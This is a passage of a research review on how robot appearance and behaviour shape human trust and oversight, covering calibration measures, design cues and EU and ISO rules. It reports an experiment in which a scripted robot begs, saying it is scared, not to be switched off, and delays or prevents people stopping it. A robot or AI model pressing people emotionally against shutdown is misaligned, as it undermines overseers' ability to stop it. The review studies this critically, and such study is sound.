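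A questionnaire might completely miss an effect of a robot's form on where people look. In *Exploring the Effect of Anthropomorphic Design on Trust in Industrial Robots*, 65 people worked with a mechanical or a human-like robot in a virtual assembly plant. Trust rose in both groups, and the researchers found no significant difference between them, but the groups could still have differed in where they looked.

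An experiment by Merwin and colleagues provides the clearest evidence that a robot's shape can change people's behavior. They tracked people's eyes while a human hand, a humanoid robot's hand or a robot's three-pronged gripper pointed. All three pointed in the same directions and were equally reliable. People looked ahead to where the human and humanoid hands pointed, but they didn't use the gripper's cue. How much they said they trusted each hand was not directly related to whether they used its cue.

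People may have had trouble seeing that the gripper was pointing at all, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that they had more confidence in the humanoid hand. In an earlier study that Merwin and colleagues describe, people misread 18% more gestures from a stiff robot hand than from a person, and the researchers partly blamed the robot's inability to straighten a finger. But in factory tasks that involve picking up and placing objects, people have correctly followed pointing from robots with no human-like features, including a bare arm with a pointer.

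But the reason may not matter much to someone who works near a robot. If a gripper points at a spill and nobody looks, people have ignored a reliable warning, so a more human-like shape would improve reliance. The same shape would do harm if the robot often pointed at the wrong place.

### Switching a robot off

People might avoid stopping a robot if it seems alive, even though stopping it should be the simplest act of oversight. In a 2007 experiment by Bartneck and colleagues, people played a cooperative game with a robot and then had to switch it off. They hesitated three times as long if it had made intelligent and agreeable suggestions. The researchers attributed the delay to how alive the robot seemed, but its behavior during the game made the difference.

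Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, tested whether a robot could talk people out of switching it off. Their 85 participants, nearly all of them students, spent about ten minutes with a Nao, planning a week of activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The robot joked and talked about its upcoming birthday with half of them, and was polite and stuck to the task with the rest. Participants then heard over the loudspeakers that they could switch the robot off if they liked. The robot begged half of the participants not to and said it was scared.

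Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the plea left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who heard no plea. Whether the robot had been chatty or businesslike did not significantly affect this decision, but it did affect how long people took.

| Earlier conversation | Average hesitation without a plea | Average hesitation with a plea |
|---|---|---|
| Chatty | 5.1 seconds | 6.2 seconds |
| Businesslike | 4.3 seconds | 14.4 seconds |

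The researchers had expected people to hesitate longest over the chatty robot. They think an emotional plea from the businesslike robot clashed with the impression people had formed of it. A few very slow participants probably account for much of the difference, because hesitation varied enormously among people who heard the businesslike robot plead.

Every participant met the same small humanoid robot, a Nao, so the experiment shows the effect of the robot's words, not its looks. When the robot didn't plead to stay on, 41 of the 42 participants switched it off just after talking with it, in less than five seconds on average. This suggests that a human-like body alone does little to prevent people from stopping a robot, but confirming that would require a comparison with a plainer robot.

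Participants also had no particular reason to switch the robot off and faced no penalty for leaving it on. Some who left it on gave reasons that had little to do with pity. One was curious about what the robot would do next, and another was afraid of operating it incorrectly. People behave very differently when someone in charge insists. In a version of Milgram's obedience experiment that Horstmann and colleagues describe, every participant obeyed instructions to give a robot the maximum electric shock, though many felt uncomfortable. In another, everyone obeyed an instruction to smash a small robot with a hammer. A supervisor with a clear duty to stop a dangerous robot would probably do so even if it begged.

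But people might switch a robot off a little late if it pleads with them. Among those who did switch the Nao off, its plea raised the average delay from 4.7 to 10.0 seconds. A robot moving at half a meter per second would travel more than 2.5 meters during the extra delay.

A less noticed result is that 35 of the 71 people who tried to switch the robot off needed more than one attempt. Eight needed between four and seven, and the experimenter sometimes had to help. The instructor had shown everyone the button beforehand, but pressing it once produced a status report, and people had to hold it down to shut the robot off. If a robot is about to hit someone, a confusing button could be a bigger obstacle to stopping it than sympathy.

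The button was also on the robot itself, which is fine for a Nao on a table. To reach a button on a full-size walking humanoid, the supervisor would have to get much closer than the 3 meters Brooks advises people to keep away. A robot's form can therefore make it physically harder to stop, regardless of how people feel about the robot.

A robot's looks seem to affect how people feel when someone mistreats it. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 201 people each watched an online video of someone abusing one of three robots: a six-legged "spider", a simple two-legged machine or a Unitree humanoid. Viewers reported less anger about the spider (3.0) than about the two-legged robot (4.2) or the humanoid (4.1). Software analyzing webcam footage of their faces detected the most anger in those who watched the two-legged robot, but even that group averaged fewer than one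 brief angry expression for every two viewers.

The researchers found these videos in public sources, so the type of abuse varied with the robot. Someone broke the spider's legs one by one, kicked the two-legged robot until it fell over, and hit, shoved and taunted the humanoid. Viewers may have been reacting to the type of abuse more than to the robot's body. Yang and colleagues argue that uncanniness strengthens the impulse to protect a robot, because the two-legged robot was also rated the eeriest. But its eeriness score wasn't significantly higher than the humanoid's.

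The study describes these feelings as protective responses, although viewers had no chance to protect anything. Anger at someone who kicks a robot for fun is also very different from reluctance to press a stop button. The result might be relevant if stopping a robot looked violent. For example, if a guard had to knock over a malfunctioning robot, bystanders might object more if it were a humanoid than if it were a cart.

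If people do hesitate to stop some robots, the hesitation could also affect how robots learn. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend measuring how often people intervene, alongside asking them questions. In their method for estimating which movements people expect, the score for a movement is proportional to

P(movement, judging by human demonstrations) × P(nobody intervenes)

Suppose a robot can make the same reach with or without a friendly nod, and human demonstrations make the two equally likely. If people interrupt the plain reach 20% of the time but the friendly one 10% of the time because interrupting it feels rude, the friendly reach scores 0.90/0.80, or about 1.13, times as high. The software would rate the friendly reach as more predictable, even though people were only less willing to stop it. Pagliarani and colleagues say these estimates are proxies and need checking against other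 measures, such as how accurately people anticipate the robot's next action. That check should reveal the problem, because a nod doesn't help people predict where the hand is going.

### People trained to supervise

Very little of this evidence comes from people whose job is to watch robots. Robinette, Horstmann, Lin and their colleagues tested mostly or entirely students, and Holbrook and colleagues tested students and online volunteers. The results may not apply to factory staff or remote operators, who know their machines better and are responsible for what happens. Holbrook and colleagues call for studies of military, police and emergency medical personnel, and stress that their task doesn't resemble real military procedures.

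The second experiment by Haring and colleagues came closest to using a trained sample. It repeated the radar task with 91 cadets at the US Air Force Academy. Most were in their first year, with an average age of 19, and had completed boot camp and initial military training. The researchers thought people used to a chain of command might obey a robot more readily. They also wondered whether the Nao and the Roomba had been too small and cute to have any authority, so they added Baxter, which is much larger.

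The results were much the same with cadets. They obeyed robots less than they obeyed a person, and how human the robot looked had only a weak effect, so the first result is less likely to be peculiar to civilian students. But the cadets had learned to follow orders, which is different from learning to supervise a machine, and the robot was coaching them. The experiment doesn't show whether an experienced operator would check a humanoid less often than a box on wheels, or take longer to stop it.

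Training could make a robot's looks matter less, because operators usually find out how it performs. But experience can also lead people to check less, as it did with the cat-feeding robot.

A supervisor's personality may also matter. Among the civilians a robot coached in the first radar experiment, more conscientious people kept practicing longer after asking to stop (a correlation of 0.37). Employers tend to want conscientious supervisors, who may be the most inclined to go along with a robot's request.

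In the virtual city, students who said beforehand that they would rely on robots gave higher trust ratings to a robot that claimed to read people's emotions (a correlation of 0.44). The same attitude hardly predicted trust in a robot that reported physical measurements (0.07). Lin and colleagues suggest using such questionnaires to select operators and tailor their training. That would first require evidence that the ratings predict what operators do, but the students were novices who never had to act on the robot's advice.

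## Can design make trust fit performance?

Manufacturers can't choose who supervises a robot, but they can change how it looks, how it moves and what people see it do before they rely on it. Researchers have proposed several ways to design these features so that people's trust better matches how well the robot performs. But most of their experiments measured whether people liked, obeyed or trusted the robot more, and only a few can show whether people judged it more accurately.

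### Measuring the gap

In October 2026, Pagliarani and colleagues proposed a way to measure perceptual alignment, or how well people understand what a robot can do. Users would estimate the limits that matter in an interaction, such as how often the robot succeeds or how far away it can sense a person. Researchers would then subtract the measured value from each estimate, so a positive result would mean the user had overestimated. For a hospital robot that hands patients a cup of water, for example, they would compare the force a patient expects with the force the robot uses.

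Suppose a robot grasps objects successfully 60% of the time. A user who expects 90% overestimates it by 30 percentage points, and a user who expects 30% underestimates it by the same amount. These errors cancel out when averaged, so Pagliarani and colleagues want researchers to report overestimates and underestimates separately. The 60% figure also has to come from enough trials. Its margin of error would be about 21 points either way after 20 test grasps, and still about 10 after 100.

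Under the framework, researchers would also record, in the same sessions, how often people intervene, override the robot, avoid it unnecessarily or pull away from it. These rates are hard to interpret without knowing where the robot fails. Suppose it grasps 50 boxes and 50 floppy bags, and drops 2 of the boxes and 38 of the bags. As before, a check counts as a loss of 2 and a missed fault as a loss of 20.

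| What the user checks | Checks | Drops caught | Drops missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 40 | 800 |
| Half the grasps, at random | 50 | 20 | 20 | 500 |
| Only the bags | 50 | 38 | 2 | 140 |
| Everything | 100 | 40 | 0 | 200 |

The users in the second and third rows intervene equally often, and both might correctly estimate that the robot succeeds 60% of the time, but only the user in the third row knows which grasps to watch. A design that teaches people where the robot fails is therefore more useful than one that corrects their overall estimate.

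Pagliarani and colleagues proposed the framework but didn't test it in an experiment. Researchers would have to measure the gap repeatedly, because a robot may improve through software updates while users keep their first opinion of it, or its parts may wear out while users grow more confident.

### Making a robot look right for its job

A common recommendation is to match a robot's appearance to its task. In *Matching Robot Appearance and Behavior to Tasks to Improve Human-Robot Cooperation*, Goetz, Kiesler and Powers (2003) tested this against the simpler idea that people cooperate most with attractive, cheerful robots. In an online survey, people chose between pictures of robot heads for various jobs. When the heads looked feminine, people preferred human-like ones for jobs such as museum guide and retail clerk, and machine-like ones for jobs such as lab assistant and security guard. The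 pattern was weaker for masculine heads.

The other two experiments varied how a robot spoke while keeping its appearance the same. When the robot asked people to exercise, they kept going for 53 seconds with the serious version and 25 seconds with the playful one. When it asked them to invent jellybean recipes, they cooperated more with the playful version.

These results concern preference and compliance. Goetz and colleagues didn't vary how capable the robot was, so their results can't show whether a matching design makes trust more accurate. Such a design could even make trust less accurate. A security robot may look right for the job whether or not it can detect an intruder, and a guard who is reassured by its appearance may check its work less often.

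### Lowering expectations

Companies could also promise less. In *Judging a bot by its cover* (Paepcke and Takayama, 2010), researchers raised or lowered 24 people's expectations of a robot dinosaur (Pleo) or a robot dog (AIBO) before they met it. This changed what people believed the robot could do, and those with low expectations were less disappointed. But each combination of robot and expectation had only about six people.

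Warnings may also help people cope with failure. UC Santa Cruz's *Robotic etiquette* describes an experiment by Laurel Riek in which people hung a large banner with the help of a robot that made deliberate mistakes, such as dropping its end. People who had heard that it might malfunction recovered from the errors more quickly. Quick recovery is useful in a supervisor, but it doesn't mean these people had a more accurate idea of how often the robot would fail.

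Expectations can also be too low, and Dennler, Ruan and colleagues point out in *MUFaSAA Dataset* that people may then expect a robot to be useless. Suppose a company has two robots that succeed 60% and 95% of the time, and its supervisors expect 92% from both. A general warning that lowers their expectation to 77% brings it closer to the first robot's success rate but further from the second's.

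| What supervisors hear | Gap for the 60% robot | Gap for the 95% robot | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | +32 points | −3 points | 4.5 |
| A general warning | +17 points | −18 points | 2 |
| Each robot's success rate | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

The general warning leaves the average error at 17.5 points, because it makes people more accurate about one robot and less accurate about the other. It still saves money, because supervisors start checking both robots and missed faults are expensive. A general warning can therefore be worth giving even though it only lowers trust. Telling supervisors how each robot performs is cheaper still, because they then don't need to check the better one.

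### Showing an inability through movement

A robot could instead show people when it has reached a particular limit. In *Expressing Robot Incapability*, Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018) developed movements that show what a robot is trying to do and why it can't. If a cup is too heavy, for example, the robot keeps its hand on the cup and raises its elbow, as though straining to lift it.

The software finds these movements by making the elbow, shoulder and base imitate what the hand would have done. It gives each body part's movement the score

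distance moved × distance the hand should have moved × (cos *θ*)^*k*

where *θ* is the angle between the two directions. It looks for a smooth movement with a high total score that doesn't hit anything.

A larger *k* gives direction more weight. Suppose the hand should have moved straight up, and the elbow can either rise 8 centimeters vertically or move 10 centimeters at an angle of 30 degrees to the vertical. Leaving out the hand's distance, which is the same for both, the vertical movement scores 8. The angled one scores 8.7 if *k* is 1 but only 6.5 if *k* is 3, the value the researchers used in their user studies. With *k* at 3, the software selects the vertical movement, even though it is shorter.

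Kwon and colleagues showed 120 people online videos of a simulated robot failing at one of five tasks, such as opening a locked cabinet. Half saw the expressive attempt, and half saw the robot repeatedly return to the point where it had failed. When participants ranked the robot's possible goals, 95% of those who saw the expressive attempt put the correct goal at the top, compared with 60% of the others. The expressive group was also better at identifying why the robot had failed.

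Participants then compared both versions and rated the expressive robot as more trustworthy. It had failed just as completely as the other, so the extra trust didn't reflect better performance. That trust may still have been reasonable, because people can help a robot more easily if they can see what is wrong. But the experiment didn't test whether participants could predict what else the robot could or couldn't do, so it shows that they understood one failure better and trusted the robot more, but not that their trust was better calibrated.

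The method also covers only tasks in which the robot's hand gets stuck. It can't express a weak grip or a failure to see something, and a robot can't use it for a problem it hasn't noticed.

### Warning people before a mistake

A warning is more useful if it comes before the mistake. In later experiments by Van den Brule and colleagues, some participants learned that a robot's gestures predicted poor performance. They rated that robot as more trustworthy than one whose gestures predicted nothing, and they acted right after a gesture to limit the damage. This is better evidence of calibration than a change in average trust, because people adjusted their behavior as the robot's reliability changed from moment to moment.

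The trembling robot in Van den Brule's thesis gave a much less reliable warning. Its accurate version trembled about three times as often as it made mistakes, so at least two-thirds of its trembling accompanied correct gestures.

Even with a good warning signal, it may not be safe to ignore the robot when it gives no warning. Suppose the robot that drops 40 of 100 objects gives a warning before 32 of those drops, and also before 6 of its 60 successful grasps. Of the 62 grasps without a warning, 8 still end in drops, so the success rate is 87%. At the earlier prices, checking is worthwhile when the success rate is below 90%, so the supervisor should keep checking every grasp.

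Pagliarani and colleagues want manufacturers to adopt a shared set of signals, like traffic signals, to show what a robot can and can't do, so that people don't have to learn new ones for each robot. They add that the way a robot presents its confidence affects how people use that information, so designers would also need to test the signals.

Some failures happen too quickly for a signal to help anyone nearby. Wen suggests that humanoids should monitor their own warning signs, such as a slipping foot, and move more cautiously when several occur together, but has demonstrated this only with a simulated fall.

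### Showing people the limits first

Drivers of partly automated cars often learn what the system can't do by watching it fail in their first few drives. Pagliarani and colleagues instead propose "capability onboarding", in which new users experience a robot's limits before they use it unsupervised. Aroyo and colleagues similarly suggest that passengers of autonomous vehicles might have to take safety training and pass a test.

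Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, tested a simple form of onboarding. They showed people what a machine does in critical states, meaning situations in which its choice of action matters a great deal. In one version of their method, a state is critical if

value of the best action − average value of all actions > threshold

where the values are the software's own estimates of how well things will turn out. Suppose a car is approaching a stopped van and its software values braking at 10, swerving at −20 and carrying on at −50. The average is −20, so the best action beats it by 30. On an empty road, the same actions might be worth 10, 8 and 9, and the best would beat the average by only 1.

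Because critical states come from the software's own estimates, they can show what the software has failed to learn. If a car's critical states include pedestrians at crosswalks but not elsewhere, a passenger has reason to take control when someone steps into the road away from a crosswalk.

In the main experiment, 60 people saw two programs that steered a simulated car on a highway. The programs crashed about equally often, once every 700 steps and once every 640, but the second had received less training and failed in some simple traffic situations. One group saw ten critical states from each program. A second group watched each program drive for a minute, and a third saw each program in randomly chosen states. Participants then said how likely they would be to take control in nine traffic situations, seven of them critical.

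Only people who had seen critical states were significantly more willing to take control from the worse program. They also rated their trust in the better program higher, but that difference was not significant, so a study that used only a questionnaire could have missed the effect.

This experiment is some of the clearest evidence that a preview can improve calibration, because the preview helped people distinguish a better program from a worse one. In Lee and See's terms, it improved the resolution of their trust. The experiment is weaker evidence that people would intervene at the right moment, since the main analysis combined all seven critical situations and participants never took control. People who saw critical states were also less willing to take control of either program, and the experiment can't show whether that extra trust was justified.

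In an earlier experiment with 72 participants, based on the video game Pong, people trusted a program much less after seeing it make the wrong move, but their trust didn't fall significantly when the preview left out an important situation. This suggests that a preview could fail through omission, because a missing situation is harder to notice than a wrong move and may be one that the machine doesn't recognize as dangerous. Almost half of the people who had seen a program act correctly said they would take control in a similar situation, so a good preview didn't prevent unnecessary interventions.

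Participants saw only a paddle or a small car from above, so these experiments don't show whether a preview would correct the impression an imposing humanoid makes. Users would also have to know enough about the task to recognize a bad decision, and they might need a new preview after each software update.

### Is a friendly design deceptive?

A robot can't help people who refuse to use it, so some designers try to make robots more appealing. The University of Glasgow's *Research could guide the future design of social robots* (2026) describes a study by Shaun Macdonald and Josh Yip, who used augmented-reality headsets to add virtual faces and sounds to Qoobo, a robot cushion with a tail. Twenty-four volunteers ranked the combinations by how clearly they expressed emotion, how much empathy they inspired and how appropriate they seemed. Animal-like and anime-style faces ranked equally highly.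 Macdonald argues that social robots can ease loneliness and offer some companionship to people who can't keep a pet.

The study's reported results don't cover trust or beliefs about what the robot could do. But some volunteers felt that "animalese", the nonsense speech of characters in a video game, made Qoobo seem more intelligent than the other sounds did, although its actual intelligence hadn't changed. Volunteers also said that reading the robot's emotions correctly was very important to them, yet this had little influence on which designs they preferred. Designers who choose the most popular face may therefore not get the most informative one.

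Critics object that this appeal can mislead people. Pagliarani and colleagues describe trust that comes from expressive faces, plush surfaces and selected demonstration videos as "borrowed, not earned". They cite Lacey and Caudwell's argument that cuteness in home robots is a dark pattern, a design that steers people into choices they might not otherwise make. Their criticism also applies to robots that look heroic. Fiction has taught people to associate large eyes with kindness and an armored humanoid with competence, so either design can lead people to believe in qualities the robot hasn't shown.

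Aroyo and colleagues distinguish deception about the outside world from deception about the robot itself. The robot may seem to have abilities it lacks, such as feeling empathy, or may hide abilities it has, as a plush toy with a concealed camera would. They argue that a design can deceive people even if nobody intended it to, so designers are responsible for considering how people will interpret it.

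The advice to avoid human-like design may be too simple. People sometimes overtrust a robot because they think machines don't make mistakes, and a more human-like robot might remind them that it can be wrong. That is hard to reconcile with *Almost human*, in which, when advice got worse, people's trust fell more slowly if the adviser was human-like. A robot's gaze could also draw attention to something useful, such as an exit sign. This idea has better support, since gaze can help people when it conveys accurate information.

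This dispute is only partly about calibration. Someone who wrongly believes that a robot cushion is happy to see them may come to no harm. But if they also believe that it would notice them fall and call for help, they might stop wearing an alarm. Researchers could detect the second belief by asking owners what the robot would do and comparing their answers with its abilities. But someone could know exactly what the robot can do and still object to a company selling them an imitation of affection.

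### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations, remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), and override and stop the system. The article doesn't mention a robot's shape, face or movement, although a misleading appearance could make its requirements harder to meet.

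These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. A separate article of the Act bans deceptive techniques that distort people's behavior and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. It might apply to an extreme design, but probably not to a friendly face alone.

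The EU's Machinery Regulation takes effect on January 20, 2027. It will replace an older directive and introduce a high-risk category for machinery with AI-enabled safety functions, according to AIplusInfo's *Introduction to Robot Safety Standards*. Its ergonomic requirements resemble the idea of legible movement. Where relevant, machines that learn and act with some autonomy must communicate their planned actions to operators comprehensibly, although a robot that does this could still look more capable than it is.

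ISO, the international standards organization, is developing a safety standard for walking robots because existing standards for industrial robots and driverless trucks don't cover machines that must actively keep their balance. As of June 2026, a committee was reviewing the draft, ISO 25785-1. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* reports that work started in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would put completion around mid-2028. The draft covers industrial settings, so it won't apply to humanoids in homes or on the street, and its stated scope doesn't include misleading appearance.

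A study group at the engineering association IEEE published its final report on humanoid robots in September 2025 (Oitzman, 2025, *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards*). IEEE (2025) acknowledges that existing standards don't fully address how these robots interact with people socially and psychologically. That gap could include misleading appearance, but *The Future of Humanoid Standards* (Prather) explains that the report is a roadmap for future standards, so manufacturers don't have to follow it.

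None of these rules appears to require manufacturers to find out whether people expect more from a robot than it can do, but liability may give them a reason to. Aroyo and colleagues explain that EU law treats a product as defective if it doesn't provide the safety a person is entitled to expect, so a manufacturer that emphasizes safety and trust may face a higher risk of liability. It is less clear whether a court would treat a reassuring face the same way as a reassuring advertisement.
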